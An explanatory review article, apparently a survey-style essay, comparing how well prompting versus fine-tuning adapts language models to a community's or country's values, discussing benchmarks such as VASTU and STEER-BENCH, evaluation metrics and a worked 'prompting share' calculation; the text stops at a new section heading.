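# Adapting a language model to a community's values: what prompting achieves compared with fine-tuning

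## Adapting a model to a community's values, and how the result is measured

Value specialization means changing a general-purpose language model so that its judgments or answers fit one community's norms. These norms are what the members approve of, expect or condemn, as shown by their votes, moderation decisions, survey answers or written rules. Developers mainly specialize a model by prompting it, which changes only the text it reads, or by fine-tuning it, which trains it further and changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Researchers disagree about how far prompting, the cheaper method, can substitute for fine-tuning.

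Suppose the moderators of an online forum want an assistant that judges new comments as the members would, so that it can move the good ones up the page. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) builds a test of this from 75,000 comments in 15 Reddit communities. Members of r/AskHistorians reward rigorous answers in a neutral tone, while members of r/2007scape, a forum about an online role-playing game, reward humor and the game's own jargon. An assistant that applies one general standard will misjudge comments in at least one of these communities. The moderators could describe the forum in the prompt and add a few popular comments as examples, or they could train a model on thousands of past comments and their votes. The question is how much of the improvement from training they could get from the prompt alone.

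### The methods and what they need

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, sort methods by the point at which information about people's preferences enters the system. It can enter through the input, while the weights stay fixed, or through training. (A further group of methods combines the outputs of several models.)

The simplest input is a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before every question. It may name a group, describe its norms or list its priorities. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, tried three wordings on US survey questions: an earlier survey answer that revealed the group, a short autobiographical statement, and an instruction to pretend to be a member. The details in a prompt can matter a good deal. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized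 Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, told a model which of the values at stake in a question a person ranked high and which they ranked low. Without the low-ranked values, the match between the model's advice and the person's priorities fell from 0.363 to 0.295, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A system prompt requires no training data or access to the weights, only somebody who can describe the community accurately. But it relies on the model's in-context steerability, which is how faithfully the model adopts a perspective that the prompt specifies.

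A prompt can also contain worked examples. One prompt in *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) starts with an instruction to pick the answer that strongly demonstrates care. It then gives a sample question about a husband without friends, the caring answer (have a serious conversation with him) and a sentence of reasoning, followed by the new question. For the forum, the examples would be past comments with the members' verdicts. Goyal and colleagues used three examples. A few labelled cases are enough, though each one lengthens the prompt and raises the price of every query.

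Retrieval automates the choice of what to include in the prompt. A program searches a store of text for the passages closest to the question and adds them. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) wanted models to predict how groups of Americans answer surveys. In one condition, they searched earlier survey questions for the five most similar to the new one and put these in the prompt, along with how people had answered them. The store can hold as much data as a training set, but the model reads only a few items at a time.

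Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on inputs paired with the desired output. Suh and colleagues did this with 3,229 survey questions and the answers of 22 groups. The input was a description of a group and a question, and training moved the model's probabilities for options A, B, C and so on towards the share of the group that had chosen each one. For the forum, the input would be a comment and the output its reception. This method requires access to the model's weights, or a provider willing to train them on request.

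Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it produces a complete new copy of the model for each community. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which avoids this by leaving an original weight matrix W unchanged and training two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. In OpenAI's GPT-3, a square matrix of width 12,288 has about 151 million entries, whereas B with four columns and A with four rows have about 98,000 in total. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 gigabytes with LoRA and 35 terabytes without it. A platform with hundreds of forums could therefore keep one model and a small file for each forum. LoRA works with supervised examples as well as with preferences, because it only determines which weights to train.

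Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a way of training on preferences. Its data are pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. Older methods first trained a separate model to score answers and then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can do without the separate scorer. For a question x with preferred answer w and rejected answer l, training minimizes

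−log σ( β · [ log( π(w|x) / π₀(w|x) ) − log( π(l|x) / π₀(l|x) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model assigned to it. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model can move from the starting model. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, and the pairs that the model currently orders wrongly influence training most. Training on such pairs suits values rather well, since people's values tend to show in the trade-offs they make. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used DPO to train one small LoRA module for each of 19 values, with about 137 pairs per value.

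Activation steering does not fit neatly into either category, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged but requires access to the model's internals. As a model writes, each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers run the model on text that expresses a value and on text that does not, find the direction in which the activations differ, and add that direction to the activations while the model writes an answer. It is unclear whether the extra work is worthwhile. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that, with the small open model Llama-3.2-3B, there was no statistically significant difference overall between steering towards a single value and telling the model to emphasize it.

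Access to a model's weights (its parameters) often limits which methods can be used. Poole and Jahanbakhsh could apply steering and LoRA to open models with about 8 billion parameters, but they could test only prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed Google model. Money is less of a constraint at this scale, as their experiments cost roughly $900 and took about 24 hours of GPU time. Data is more likely to be scarce. A big forum has years of votes to train on, but a small one, or a religious minority that no pollster has asked about the issue, may have almost no data.

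### Four tasks under one name

Adapting a model to a community can mean preparing it for quite different tasks. The moderators in the example need a model that recognises what members approve of. A polling firm needs one that predicts the spread of members' answers, including minority views. A researcher simulating a forum wants text that reads as if a member had written it. A community that adopts the model as its assistant may want it to act on the community's values even when the user's question does not mention them, for instance when giving advice about a family quarrel.

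Success at one of these tasks is poor evidence of success at another. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models on Reddit data and scored them separately on picking the answer a community preferred, predicting how the community's support was divided among the answers, and writing a reply in the community's style. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first at writing, as judged by three other language models, but fourth from last at picking the preferred answer. It picked correctly 32% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among about four options.

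Acting on values unprompted is the hardest of the four to test, because a model's default behavior may happen to fit the community. *SCENE* (2026), a set of simulated group chats, addresses this by pairing opposite norms. In one chat, the other members acknowledge a useful link with a bare emoji reaction, while in another they consider that dismissive and expect a written reply. Nobody states the rule, so a model that behaves the same way in both chats will fail in one of them. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) instead compares the values a model states with the values its advice displays. An automatic search for better prompts did not reliably bring the two closer together. A model that can describe a community's values correctly when asked may therefore still give advice that ignores them. Researchers probably disagree about prompting in part because they have tested different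 tasks and drawn conclusions about all of them.

### How researchers score the result

Recognition can be scored by accuracy, the proportion of right answers, but accuracy means little without the chance rate and depends on the threshold used to separate approved from unapproved comments. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids the dependence on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen approved comment above a randomly chosen unapproved one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a model answers only yes or no, as the language models of Goyal and colleagues did, the AUROC is the average of the share of approved comments the model accepts and the share of unapproved comments it rejects.

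There is as much reason to doubt the labels as the score. Goyal and colleagues counted a comment as approved if its votes put it in the top 5% for its forum, and as unapproved if they put it below the 70th percentile. They left out the comments in between, which makes the test easier than moderating a real forum. Votes also depend on when a comment appeared and how many people saw it.

The usual measure for the spread of answers is the Wasserstein distance. Santurkar and colleagues introduced it for survey answers, and *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the standard metric. If each set of answers is a pile of earth spread over numbered options, the distance is the least work, earth times steps, needed to turn one pile into the other. If every respondent answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is therefore closer than one that answers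 "not at all", though both are equally wrong when scored by accuracy. For ordered options, the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' running totals at each option. Dividing it by one less than the number of options puts the result between 0 and 1. Santurkar and colleagues subtract this result from 1, so higher is better, while Suh and colleagues report the distance itself, so lower is better.

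A distance of zero is unrealistic, because even a fresh sample drawn from the same respondents differs from the original. Suh and colleagues found that this difference was 0.031 on a set of questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. A model that gives every option the same probability scores 0.178, so the useful range is rather narrow. A model can also score a small distance while missing a minority answer entirely. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a group splits 70, 20 and 10% over three answers and a model predicts 70, 30 and 0%, which is close but leaves out the answer that one person in ten gave.

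Free-form advice needs a different measure. Poole and Jahanbakhsh took value profiles from people who had filled in a 57-item questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as achievement and tolerance, defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model then rated how strongly each piece of advice expressed each relevant value. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the values in a person's profile with their order in the advice, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse. It ignores the size of the differences between values, so a faint preference in the right order scores as well as a marked one. The model's ratings are also a weak point, since they correlated with those of human readers at only 0.48. The prompt that named the relevant values raised the rank correlation from 0.131 to 0.372, but users may hardly notice the change, since human readers of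 a sample of the advice rated the targeted values at 4.62 on a six-point scale, against 4.44 without the prompt.

### The prompting share

One ratio puts the forum's question into numbers:

prompting share = (prompted score − default score) / (fine-tuned score − default score)

The default score is the model's score when the prompt names no perspective. A share of 0 means that the prompt brought no improvement over the default, and a share of 1 means that it improved the score as much as training did. The share is negative if the prompt made the result worse. The formula also works for distances, since both differences then change sign.

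Two measures in the literature are related to the prompting share. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking how much closer a model moves to the human answers when the prompt names the group, which is in effect the share's numerator. Suh and colleagues calculate the fraction of the gap between a prompted model and the human floor that training closes, which averages about 47% for one small model. Their ratio uses the human answers as its end point. Because the prompting share uses fine-tuning instead, the share can equal 1 even when both methods give poor results.

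In a hypothetical example, a gardening forum asks its members whether the site should police swearing strictly, lightly or not at all.

| | Strictly | Lightly | Not at all | Distance from members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 50% | 30% | 20% | – |
| Default model | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Prompted model | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuned model | 45% | 35% | 20% | 0.05 |

The members' running totals are 0.50 and 0.80, leaving out the last, which is always 1. The default model's totals are 0.20 and 0.50, so its distance from the members is 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60. The prompted model's totals are 0.80 and 0.95, so its distance is 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45. The fine-tuned model's totals are 0.45 and 0.80, so its distance is 0.05 + 0 = 0.05. The prompting share is (0.45 − 0.60) / (0.05 − 0.60), or 27%. Dividing every distance by N − 1, here 2, would leave the share unchanged.

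Scoring the same predictions by accuracy on the most popular answer gives a prompting share of 100%, because the default model gets that answer wrong and the other two get it right. The prompt moved the model in the right direction but too far, so it predicted near-unanimity where barely half of the members agreed. This error is serious if the forum wants to know how divided its members are, but harmless if it only wants to know what most of them favour. A prompting share is therefore nearly meaningless unless the task and measure are reported with it.

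The ratio is also misleading unless the same model was both prompted and fine-tuned, and published comparisons often don't meet this condition. Goyal and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, with prompts, to fine-tuned models of 4 billion parameters. The best AUROC was 0.62 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for the small models. It is informative that the much smaller models did better, but the ratio can't be calculated from these scores because the two methods started from different models. The prompts also contained at most three labelled comments, while the training sets contained up to 4,000 per community, so the comparison partly measures the effect of having more data.

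A weak starting model also distorts the share of training's gain that prompting achieves. Suh and colleagues used the same prompts and training data on models of very different strength. With uniform guessing (0.178) as the baseline instead of a true default, a prompt that named the group took Llama-2-7B to 0.173 and training took it to 0.106, a share of 7%. With the larger and newer Llama-3-70B, the prompt reached 0.138 and training 0.094, a share of 48%. Both models are several generations old, so neither figure can be assumed to hold for current ones. The share is also unstable when training gains little, because the denominator is then close to zero.

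Finally, the share depends on how good the prompt was. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA with DPO and no value prompt raised the rank correlation from 0.131 to 0.377. Prompting with the person's whole value profile raised it to 0.292, which is 65% of that gain. Prompting with only the values that mattered to the question raised it to 0.372, or 98% of the gain. If only the whole-profile prompt had been tested, about a third of the gain would have seemed to require training. A low share may therefore reflect an elicitation gap, the difference between what a model does under ordinary prompting and what it can do with better elicitation, so the share is best read as a minimum for what prompting can achieve.

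## The case that prompting is enough

In the experiment on individual value profiles, a better prompt raised the prompting share from 65% to 98%, which suggests that a sufficiently good prompt might always work. The argument for this starts with the base model, which has been pretrained but not yet trained as an assistant. It has learned to predict how text continues. Threads in r/AskHistorians and r/2007scape continue very differently, so a model that predicts both well must have learned a good deal about what each forum's members praise and mock. Fine-tuning on the forum's votes would then mostly repeat what the model learned in pretraining, and the prompt would only need to identify the forum.

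A small or private community whose writing is not in the training data is harder to prompt for, because the prompt has to describe the community's norms as well as name it. Defenders of prompting can accept this, since they need only claim that a capable model can apply norms it has just read.

The view that prompting is enough predicts that, given the same data about a community, a well-prompted model should do about as well as a fine-tuned one. This prediction can be tested, although the view risks becoming unfalsifiable if its defenders blame every failure on the prompt.

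### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea goes back to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the later training that turns it into an assistant, only teaches it which format to use with users. To test this, they fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared its answers to 300 new prompts with those of commercial assistants, and rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

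This was still a small amount of fine-tuning, and it aimed at one uniform style. Zhou and colleagues had to work around community norms to get that style. They could collect top-voted answers from Stack Exchange automatically, but they picked the Reddit examples by hand because the most upvoted replies there were often jokes or trolling. Their result shows that a model can learn an assistant's manner from 1,000 examples, but it is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can learn the manner of r/2007scape.

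Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) adapted base models without any training in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They first took answers written by fine-tuned assistants and checked which token (a word or part of one) the corresponding base model would have chosen at each position. The base model's first choice was the same token in 77.7% of positions, and the assistant's token was among its top three in 92.2%. The exceptions were mostly stylistic words such as "However" and "Thank", along with words that introduce a warning or a refusal. They then gave base models a system prompt and three examples in the style of a polite, well-organised assistant. On 1,000 instructions, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B with this prompt matched or beat their developers' fine-tuned versions.

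The 77.7% figure is weaker evidence than it may seem, because at each position the base model saw everything the fine-tuned model had written so far. Once an answer begins with "I cannot", the rest is largely predictable. The tokens that did change include those that determine whether the assistant helps or refuses, which is where its values are most visible. When the task is to answer yes or no about a forum comment, changing that one token reverses the decision.

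Later work supports the hypothesis more for style than for ability. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) repeated the comparison with more base models and found that prompted models fell short of their official fine-tuned versions in all but the two cases that Lin and colleagues had reported. The prompted models did much worse on the second turn of a conversation, perhaps because the prompt contained only single-turn examples. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), 100 training examples were enough to fix a model's formatting on mathematics and multi-step questions, but the well-formatted answers were still wrong, and reasoning kept improving with more data. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) likewise equates the superficial part of alignment with changes in style, such as opening a solution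 with "To find". *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base models and assistants is stylistic but argues that reasoning may not be. The hypothesis survives in a more exact form in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), which measures the length of the shortest program that can adapt a pretrained model to a task and finds that a few kilobytes can be enough.

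Some community norms seem to be matters of style, such as a neutral tone, while others take knowledge and judgment, such as recognising a rigorous answer about the Byzantine tax system. The hypothesis therefore can't settle whether prompts are enough for norms, and that question has to be answered by experiments that measured norms directly.

### Naming a country in the prompt

Most of these experiments concern national cultures, because large surveys provide something to compare the model with. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), an influential early example, Tao, Viberg and colleagues put ten survey questions to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. Social scientists use these questions to place countries on a map with two axes, one running from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. The researchers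 then repeated the questions for each of 107 countries and territories, telling the model that it was an average person born and living there.

Naming the country in the prompt reduced the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and the country's from 2.42 to 1.57. With the older GPT-3, it fell only from 2.39 to 2.11. The effect varied widely by country. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its default answers were already within 0.20 of Finland's, and the prompt increased that distance to 2.43. The fit improved for 71% of countries with GPT-4o and 81% with GPT-4-turbo. It would help developers to check the default answers before adding a prompt, but that would not have prevented every failure, since the distance from Taiwan started at 2.40 and rose to 3.94. Tao and colleagues took the results as support for the idea that language models are compressed versions of human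 culture. They did not fine-tune any models, so their figures measure the gain from prompting but not how large it is relative to the gain from fine-tuning.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested newer models from more companies. They asked eight models the 24 questions in a survey by Geert Hofstede, a researcher on national cultures, 50 times per country, and calculated scores on six cultural dimensions such as individualism. Naming the country in the prompt brought seven of the models' scores closer overall to those of the six countries. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance from the countries' scores fell from 1,037 to 792. The total for the eighth model, Llama 3.1, rose by more than a quarter.

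| Country named in the prompt | Change in total distance, all eight models |
|---|---|
| India | −22.3% |
| Japan | −19.1% |
| China | −17.2% |
| United States | −13.2% |
| Iran | +3.5% |
| France | +13.6% |

The small deterioration for Iran may not mean much, but the one for France does, because every model that Luther and Brown told to be French ended up closer to the United States than to France. Newer models did not reliably adapt better. GPT-4 had the smallest total distance of the eight models when the prompt named the country. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 varied their answers most from country to country and seem to have moved too far, like the prompted model in the gardening example.

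The country prompt in both studies was a handwritten sentence, and there is no reason to think its wording was the best possible. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) automated the search for better wording with DSPy, a software framework for optimising prompts. One model proposes instructions, the model under test answers Tao and colleagues' ten questions under each, and the program keeps the instructions that bring the answers closest to those of real respondents. The best of the four set-ups combined a broad search with a large model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the proposer. It improved on the handwritten prompt for four of five open models, all but Llama 3.3. With a one-billion-parameter proposer, the gains were smaller or absent for most models.

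Eren and colleagues optimised the instruction on 80% of the countries and tested it on the remaining 20%. The search never saw survey answers from the held-out countries, so whatever the model got right about them must have come from its own knowledge, which the handwritten prompt had failed to bring out. This is what one would expect if prompting is enough. However, the test used the same ten multiple-choice questions throughout, all in English, and optimisation made the fit worse for some countries. Optimisation also needs survey data, which removes one of the usual advantages of a prompt.

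*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested which values a prompt can shift in two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, using a simpler, ten-value version of Schwartz's scheme. For each value, the researchers looked for the least intensive intervention that shifted the model's score by roughly as much as national populations differ. They tried a prompt first, then step-by-step reasoning, then fine-tuning, with further pretraining as a last resort. A prompt was enough for 12 or 13 of the 20 combinations of model and value (the paper's tables are inconsistent about one of them).

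Power and Tradition were the main exceptions. A prompt shifted Llama's score for Power by 0.165, compared with 0.835 for supervised fine-tuning. But how far prompting shifts Power depends partly on how one measures it. On a second dataset, prompts moved Power by about 0.33 in both models, which counted as sufficient. Qwen's score had also moved by 0.33 on the first dataset, more than the shift that counted as sufficient for Conformity, but Zhang and colleagues still assigned Power to fine-tuning because training moved it so much further. Tradition is a more convincing exception, because prompts moved it by only about 0.2 in either model on either dataset. Fine-tuning moved it by 0.55 in Llama but by no more than 0.23 in Qwen, so a value that is hard to shift by prompting may also be hard to shift by ordinary training. All these figures measure how far a score moved, and even a large shift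 might not match the values of the intended community.

### Putting the norms themselves in the prompt

A prompt that only names a group relies on what the model already knows about it. A prompt can instead state the group's norms, and *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and Sang, 2025) compared this with training a model on them. This is close to the comparison needed to argue that prompting is enough, because both methods started from the same data. The data were the most popular answers in each of 18 countries to 65 World Values Survey questions (five on each of 13 topics).

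Written norms rarely exist for a whole country, so the researchers had a model extract them. It turned each question and its most popular answer into a sentence about the country, then condensed the sentences on each topic into a broader norm. From five American answers about religion, it derived the norm that Americans hold core beliefs about God, life after death, heaven and hell, and that these beliefs shape their view of the world. For each test question, the researchers added the norms on its topic to the prompt, a simple form of retrieval. For the training condition, they had the model write out its reasoning with the norms in the prompt, then trained it on that reasoning with the norms removed, so that it would learn to recall them unaided. Finally, they trained it with DPO on right and wrong answers.

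The scores below run up to 100 and measure how close the model's choices came to each country's most popular answers.

| Model | Country named only | Survey answers in prompt | Norms in prompt | Best fine-tuning result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 61.22 | 60.38 | 61.66 | 62.48 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 64.13 | 62.05 | 65.80 | 64.91 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 65.55 | 67.21 | 68.24 | 66.90 |

With the largest model, putting norms in the prompt added 2.69 points, about twice the 1.35 added by the best fine-tuning, even though the starting prompt already named the country. With the smallest model, fine-tuning added more than prompting. Only the 14B model was fine-tuned on the norms; the other two were fine-tuned on the survey answers. Putting raw survey answers in the prompt made the two smaller models worse, while norms derived from the same answers helped.

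This result may not generalise. Sixty-five questions is very little training data, and a large forum with years of votes would give fine-tuning a better chance. The score is also based only on the majority answer. That may be why norms drawn from the full ranking of answers, which reflect more of the minority opinion, added just 0.39 points with the 14B model.

More capable models seem to make better use of written norms. Wang and colleagues conclude more specifically that stronger reasoners benefit more. The gain from norms did rise from 0.44 to 1.67 to 2.69 points across their three reasoning models, but so did the models' general ability. Comparing them with ordinary models of the same size, which answer without a long chain of thought, is a better test and shows only a slight advantage. Norms added 2.69 points to the 14B reasoning model and 2.30 to its ordinary counterpart, which ended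 up with the higher score. More capable models are also better at writing norms, as the 7B model improved when it received norms from the larger two. If the trend continues well beyond 14 billion parameters, prompting should work better with today's leading models than in most published comparisons, but that is an extrapolation from three small models.

### The practical argument

A prompt may be the better choice even if it scores somewhat lower than fine-tuning. A platform can serve r/AskHistorians and r/2007scape from one model and change only the prompt. LoRA narrows this advantage because its adapter files are small, but the platform still has to train and test an adapter for each forum, and do so again when it moves to a new model.

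People can also read a prompt. If the extracted norm about American religion is wrong or out of date, a member can point to the sentence and a moderator can rewrite it in a minute, which nobody can do with trained weights. This is perhaps the best reason for a community to prefer prompts if it wants a say in how an assistant represents it.

Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, add that training fixes values in the weights, whereas an assistant may need to adapt to whoever is in the conversation. When they told an old 13-billion-parameter model which value to express in its next line of a dialogue, it scored 0.83 for expressing that value, compared with 0.57 with a neutral prompt. The gain was 0.46 for self-direction but only 0.10 for conformity. An automatic classifier of moderate accuracy produced the scores.

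More groups can use prompting than fine-tuning. Anyone can write a system prompt, even for a closed model. Tao and colleagues point out that few groups have the resources to fine-tune a model on their own culture, and their examples of tailored models come from a national AI center in Sweden and the government of Japan. Zhang and colleagues would reserve fine-tuning for values that cheaper methods fail to instill, partly because training on a narrow task can disturb a model's behavior on other tasks. However, long prompts cost more to run, which is partly why Wang and colleagues tried to train the norms into the model.

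### Where prompts fall short

Prompted models still make many mistakes about communities. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit forums, such as r/Parenting and r/Childfree. GPT-4o read comments from both forums in a pair, wrote multiple-choice questions that their members would answer differently, and gave each forum's answer. The best models matched these answers about 65% of the time, compared with 81% for people.

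The gap is hard to interpret because people had an easier test. They chose between two options, while the models chose among four, and Chen and colleagues dropped people's answers about forums they did not know. Chen and colleagues also describe the 81% as accuracy in one place and as Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, in another.

Fine-tuning did not close the gap. Chen and colleagues compared models given 12 sample questions and answers on the same topic in the prompt with models fine-tuned on all the forum's samples. Qwen-2.5-14B scored 60.7% with the prompt and 56.5% after fine-tuning, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.5% and 50.9%. Only the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, did better with fine-tuning, at 37.7% against 34.0%. Each forum supplied only 200 to 500 samples, which Chen and colleagues suspect is too few to train on. So, like the experiment with survey norms,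 this one mainly shows that prompting makes better use of a small amount of data than fine-tuning does.

The benchmark counts against the simplest version of the case for prompting, in which the prompt only selects among communities the model already knows. Most models did best when the prompt included the forum's own answers, though the two Claude models did best with just the forum's name. For most models, then, the prompt supplied information they either lacked or could not retrieve from the name alone.

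A bias that models share is more troubling than scattered errors because it will misrepresent the same communities every time. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to take a country's perspective. The instruction moved the answers towards that country's values more effectively than asking in its language did. Combining the two worked no better than giving the instruction in English. But whatever the prompt, the answers stayed too close to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The models were neutral on most topics and progressive on a few, such as social tolerance, regardless of where their developers were based.

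This fits Luther and Brown's finding that models gave more American answers when asked to take a French perspective. Defenders of prompting can reply that a plain instruction to adopt a perspective is a weak prompt, and Eren and colleagues' optimised instructions did bring answers closer to survey results, though answers for some countries remained far off. The bias favors fine-tuning only if fine-tuning is shown to remove it.

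The wording of a prompt affects the answers even when the facts in it stay the same. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), compares three ways of mentioning a country: as the user's home, as the home of a person the model should play, and as a population whose answers the model should forecast. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were tested on 101 questions based on the World Values Survey. For three of the four, forecasting moved the answers most reliably towards those of real respondents, while adapting to a user and playing a person were weaker or less stable. The answers improved mostly on subjects such as religion and gender roles, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

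This helps the case for prompting in one respect. Tao, Luther and Eren and their colleagues all asked models to answer as a person from the country, so they may have underestimated the models' knowledge. But a forecast suits polling and moderation better than advice. To give advice, the model has to adapt to its user, and asking it to do so is one of the framings that worked less well. A developer could have the model forecast the community's view and then use that forecast to give advice, though models do not always act on values they can state.

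## The case that community norms must be trained in

A prompt can only convey norms that somebody has put into words. The case for training starts from the claim that much of what a community values is unwritten. A regular on r/2007scape can tell a good joke about the game from a stale one but would struggle to write down the difference. But the community has produced thousands of comments with votes on them, and a model trained on enough of these may learn distinctions that nobody has described.

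If community norms must be trained in, fine-tuned models should beat prompted ones even when the prompt contains the community's written rules. A model trained on one community should also do better on that community than a model trained on many communities together, since otherwise it has learned something more general than that community's norms. There is much better evidence for the first prediction than for the second.

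### Recognising the comments a community values

Goyal and colleagues make the case most directly with VASTU, which covers 15 forums, three each on gaming, science, questions and answers, advice, and politics. They asked several kinds of model whether a forum's members had approved of a comment.

GPT-4o and two smaller OpenAI models were tested with four prompts: a plain question, an instruction to reason step by step, three labelled comments from the forum, and an explanation of Schwartz's ten basic values. GPT-4o's AUROC (0.5 is chance) was 0.58 with the plain question, 0.56 with step-by-step reasoning, and 0.60 with either the examples or the values. GPT-5-mini, a newer model that reasons before it answers, scored no higher than 0.57 with any prompt.

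They then added context to the plain question and to the input of two small models they had fine-tuned with LoRA. The parent comment is the one the author was replying to.

| Model | Comment only | Plus forum description | Plus description and parent comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
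| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The forum description added only 0.01 for the fine-tuned models, presumably because they had already learned most of what it contained. The parent comment added another 0.05 for them but 0.01 for GPT-4o. Many popular comments are quick replies that mean little on their own, and the fine-tuned models seem to have learned what a good reply looks like.

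The best result, 0.74, came from ModernBERT. It is an encoder, a model that turns text into numbers for a classifier instead of writing a reply. Even logistic regression, a simple statistical method, reached 0.69 when the researchers trained it separately on each forum. Its inputs were a numerical summary of the comment's meaning and measures of features such as politeness, readability and toxicity.

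With the plain prompt, the language models rejected more than 80% of the comments that members had valued. Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and its stated reasoning. GPT-4o tended to treat short or punchy comments as low-effort, penalize swearing, and dismiss gaming in-jokes as irrelevant. In expert forums, it also approved of comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong. Goyal and colleagues suspect that safety training has led the models to equate desirable comments with sanitized ones. Prompts that asked for reasoning or explained Schwartz's values reduced the rejection rate for valued comments by nearly 30 percentage points, but the models remained stricter than the fine-tuned ones.

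A single standard of quality would fit these forums badly. The researchers examined which features drove the predictions of another simple classifier. Polite and supportive language was the strongest sign of a valued comment in the advice forums, but it counted slightly against a comment in gaming, science and politics. Talking about oneself helped in the advice forums and hurt in the science ones.

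### Problems with the Reddit comparison

Fine-tuning's advantage over prompting in VASTU may come largely from the thousands of labelled comments used for training, since prompting mostly beat fine-tuning in STEER-BENCH, where the training sets were far smaller. A fairer comparison would have used a prompt with several hundred comments instead of three. Goyal and colleagues also don't report results for a prompt that combines the parent comment with either the examples or the values.

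The wording of the prompt probably explains some of the missed comments too. The researchers asked whether a comment was likely to reach the top 5% of upvotes. Only 5% of comments on a real forum do, but half of those in the test did, because the researchers had balanced the two classes. Fine-tuned models could learn this proportion from their training labels. A prompted model that answered the question literally would reject most of the valued comments, however well it could predict the forum's preferences.

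The encoder gave each comment a graded score, while the prompted models answered only "high" or "low". Reducing graded scores to two labels usually lowers the AUROC. For example, a model whose graded scores earn 0.74, like ModernBERT's, would drop to 0.58 if its threshold were so high that it missed 80% of valued comments, assuming that the scores of valued and other comments follow bell curves of equal width. GPT-4o also got 0.58 with the plain question, so its low score could in principle come from its threshold rather than from poor knowledge of the forums. The two explanations can't be separated without graded scores for GPT-4o.

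It isn't clear how the LoRA models were scored. Goyal and colleagues describe the models' output as labels, but the reported results are inconsistent with that. The F1 score combines the share of valued comments that a model finds with the share of its "high" answers that are right. On balanced data, labels with an AUROC of 0.71 imply an F1 score of at least about 0.59, but the paper reports 0.49 for Gemma. If the 0.71 came from graded scores, some of Gemma's lead over GPT-4o is an artifact of the scoring.

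VASTU also gives only weak support to the idea that each community needs its own training. ModernBERT scored 0.74 on average when trained on each forum separately and 0.73 when trained on all 15 together, so much of what it learned may be what Reddit users in general upvote. But each separate model had about a fifteenth of the data and still did slightly better, which suggests that a forum's own votes are more useful for training than other forums' votes. The paper is inconsistent about whether the LoRA models were trained separately for each forum, so their results don't help settle the question.

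Finally, the comments date from 2016 and 2017, and tastes have changed since, so a model that accurately predicts what r/science values now could score lower. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini are also several generations old. The ranking of methods, at least, stayed the same when Goyal and colleagues counted the top 1% or 10% of comments as valued instead of the top 5%.

### Moderation with the rules in the prompt

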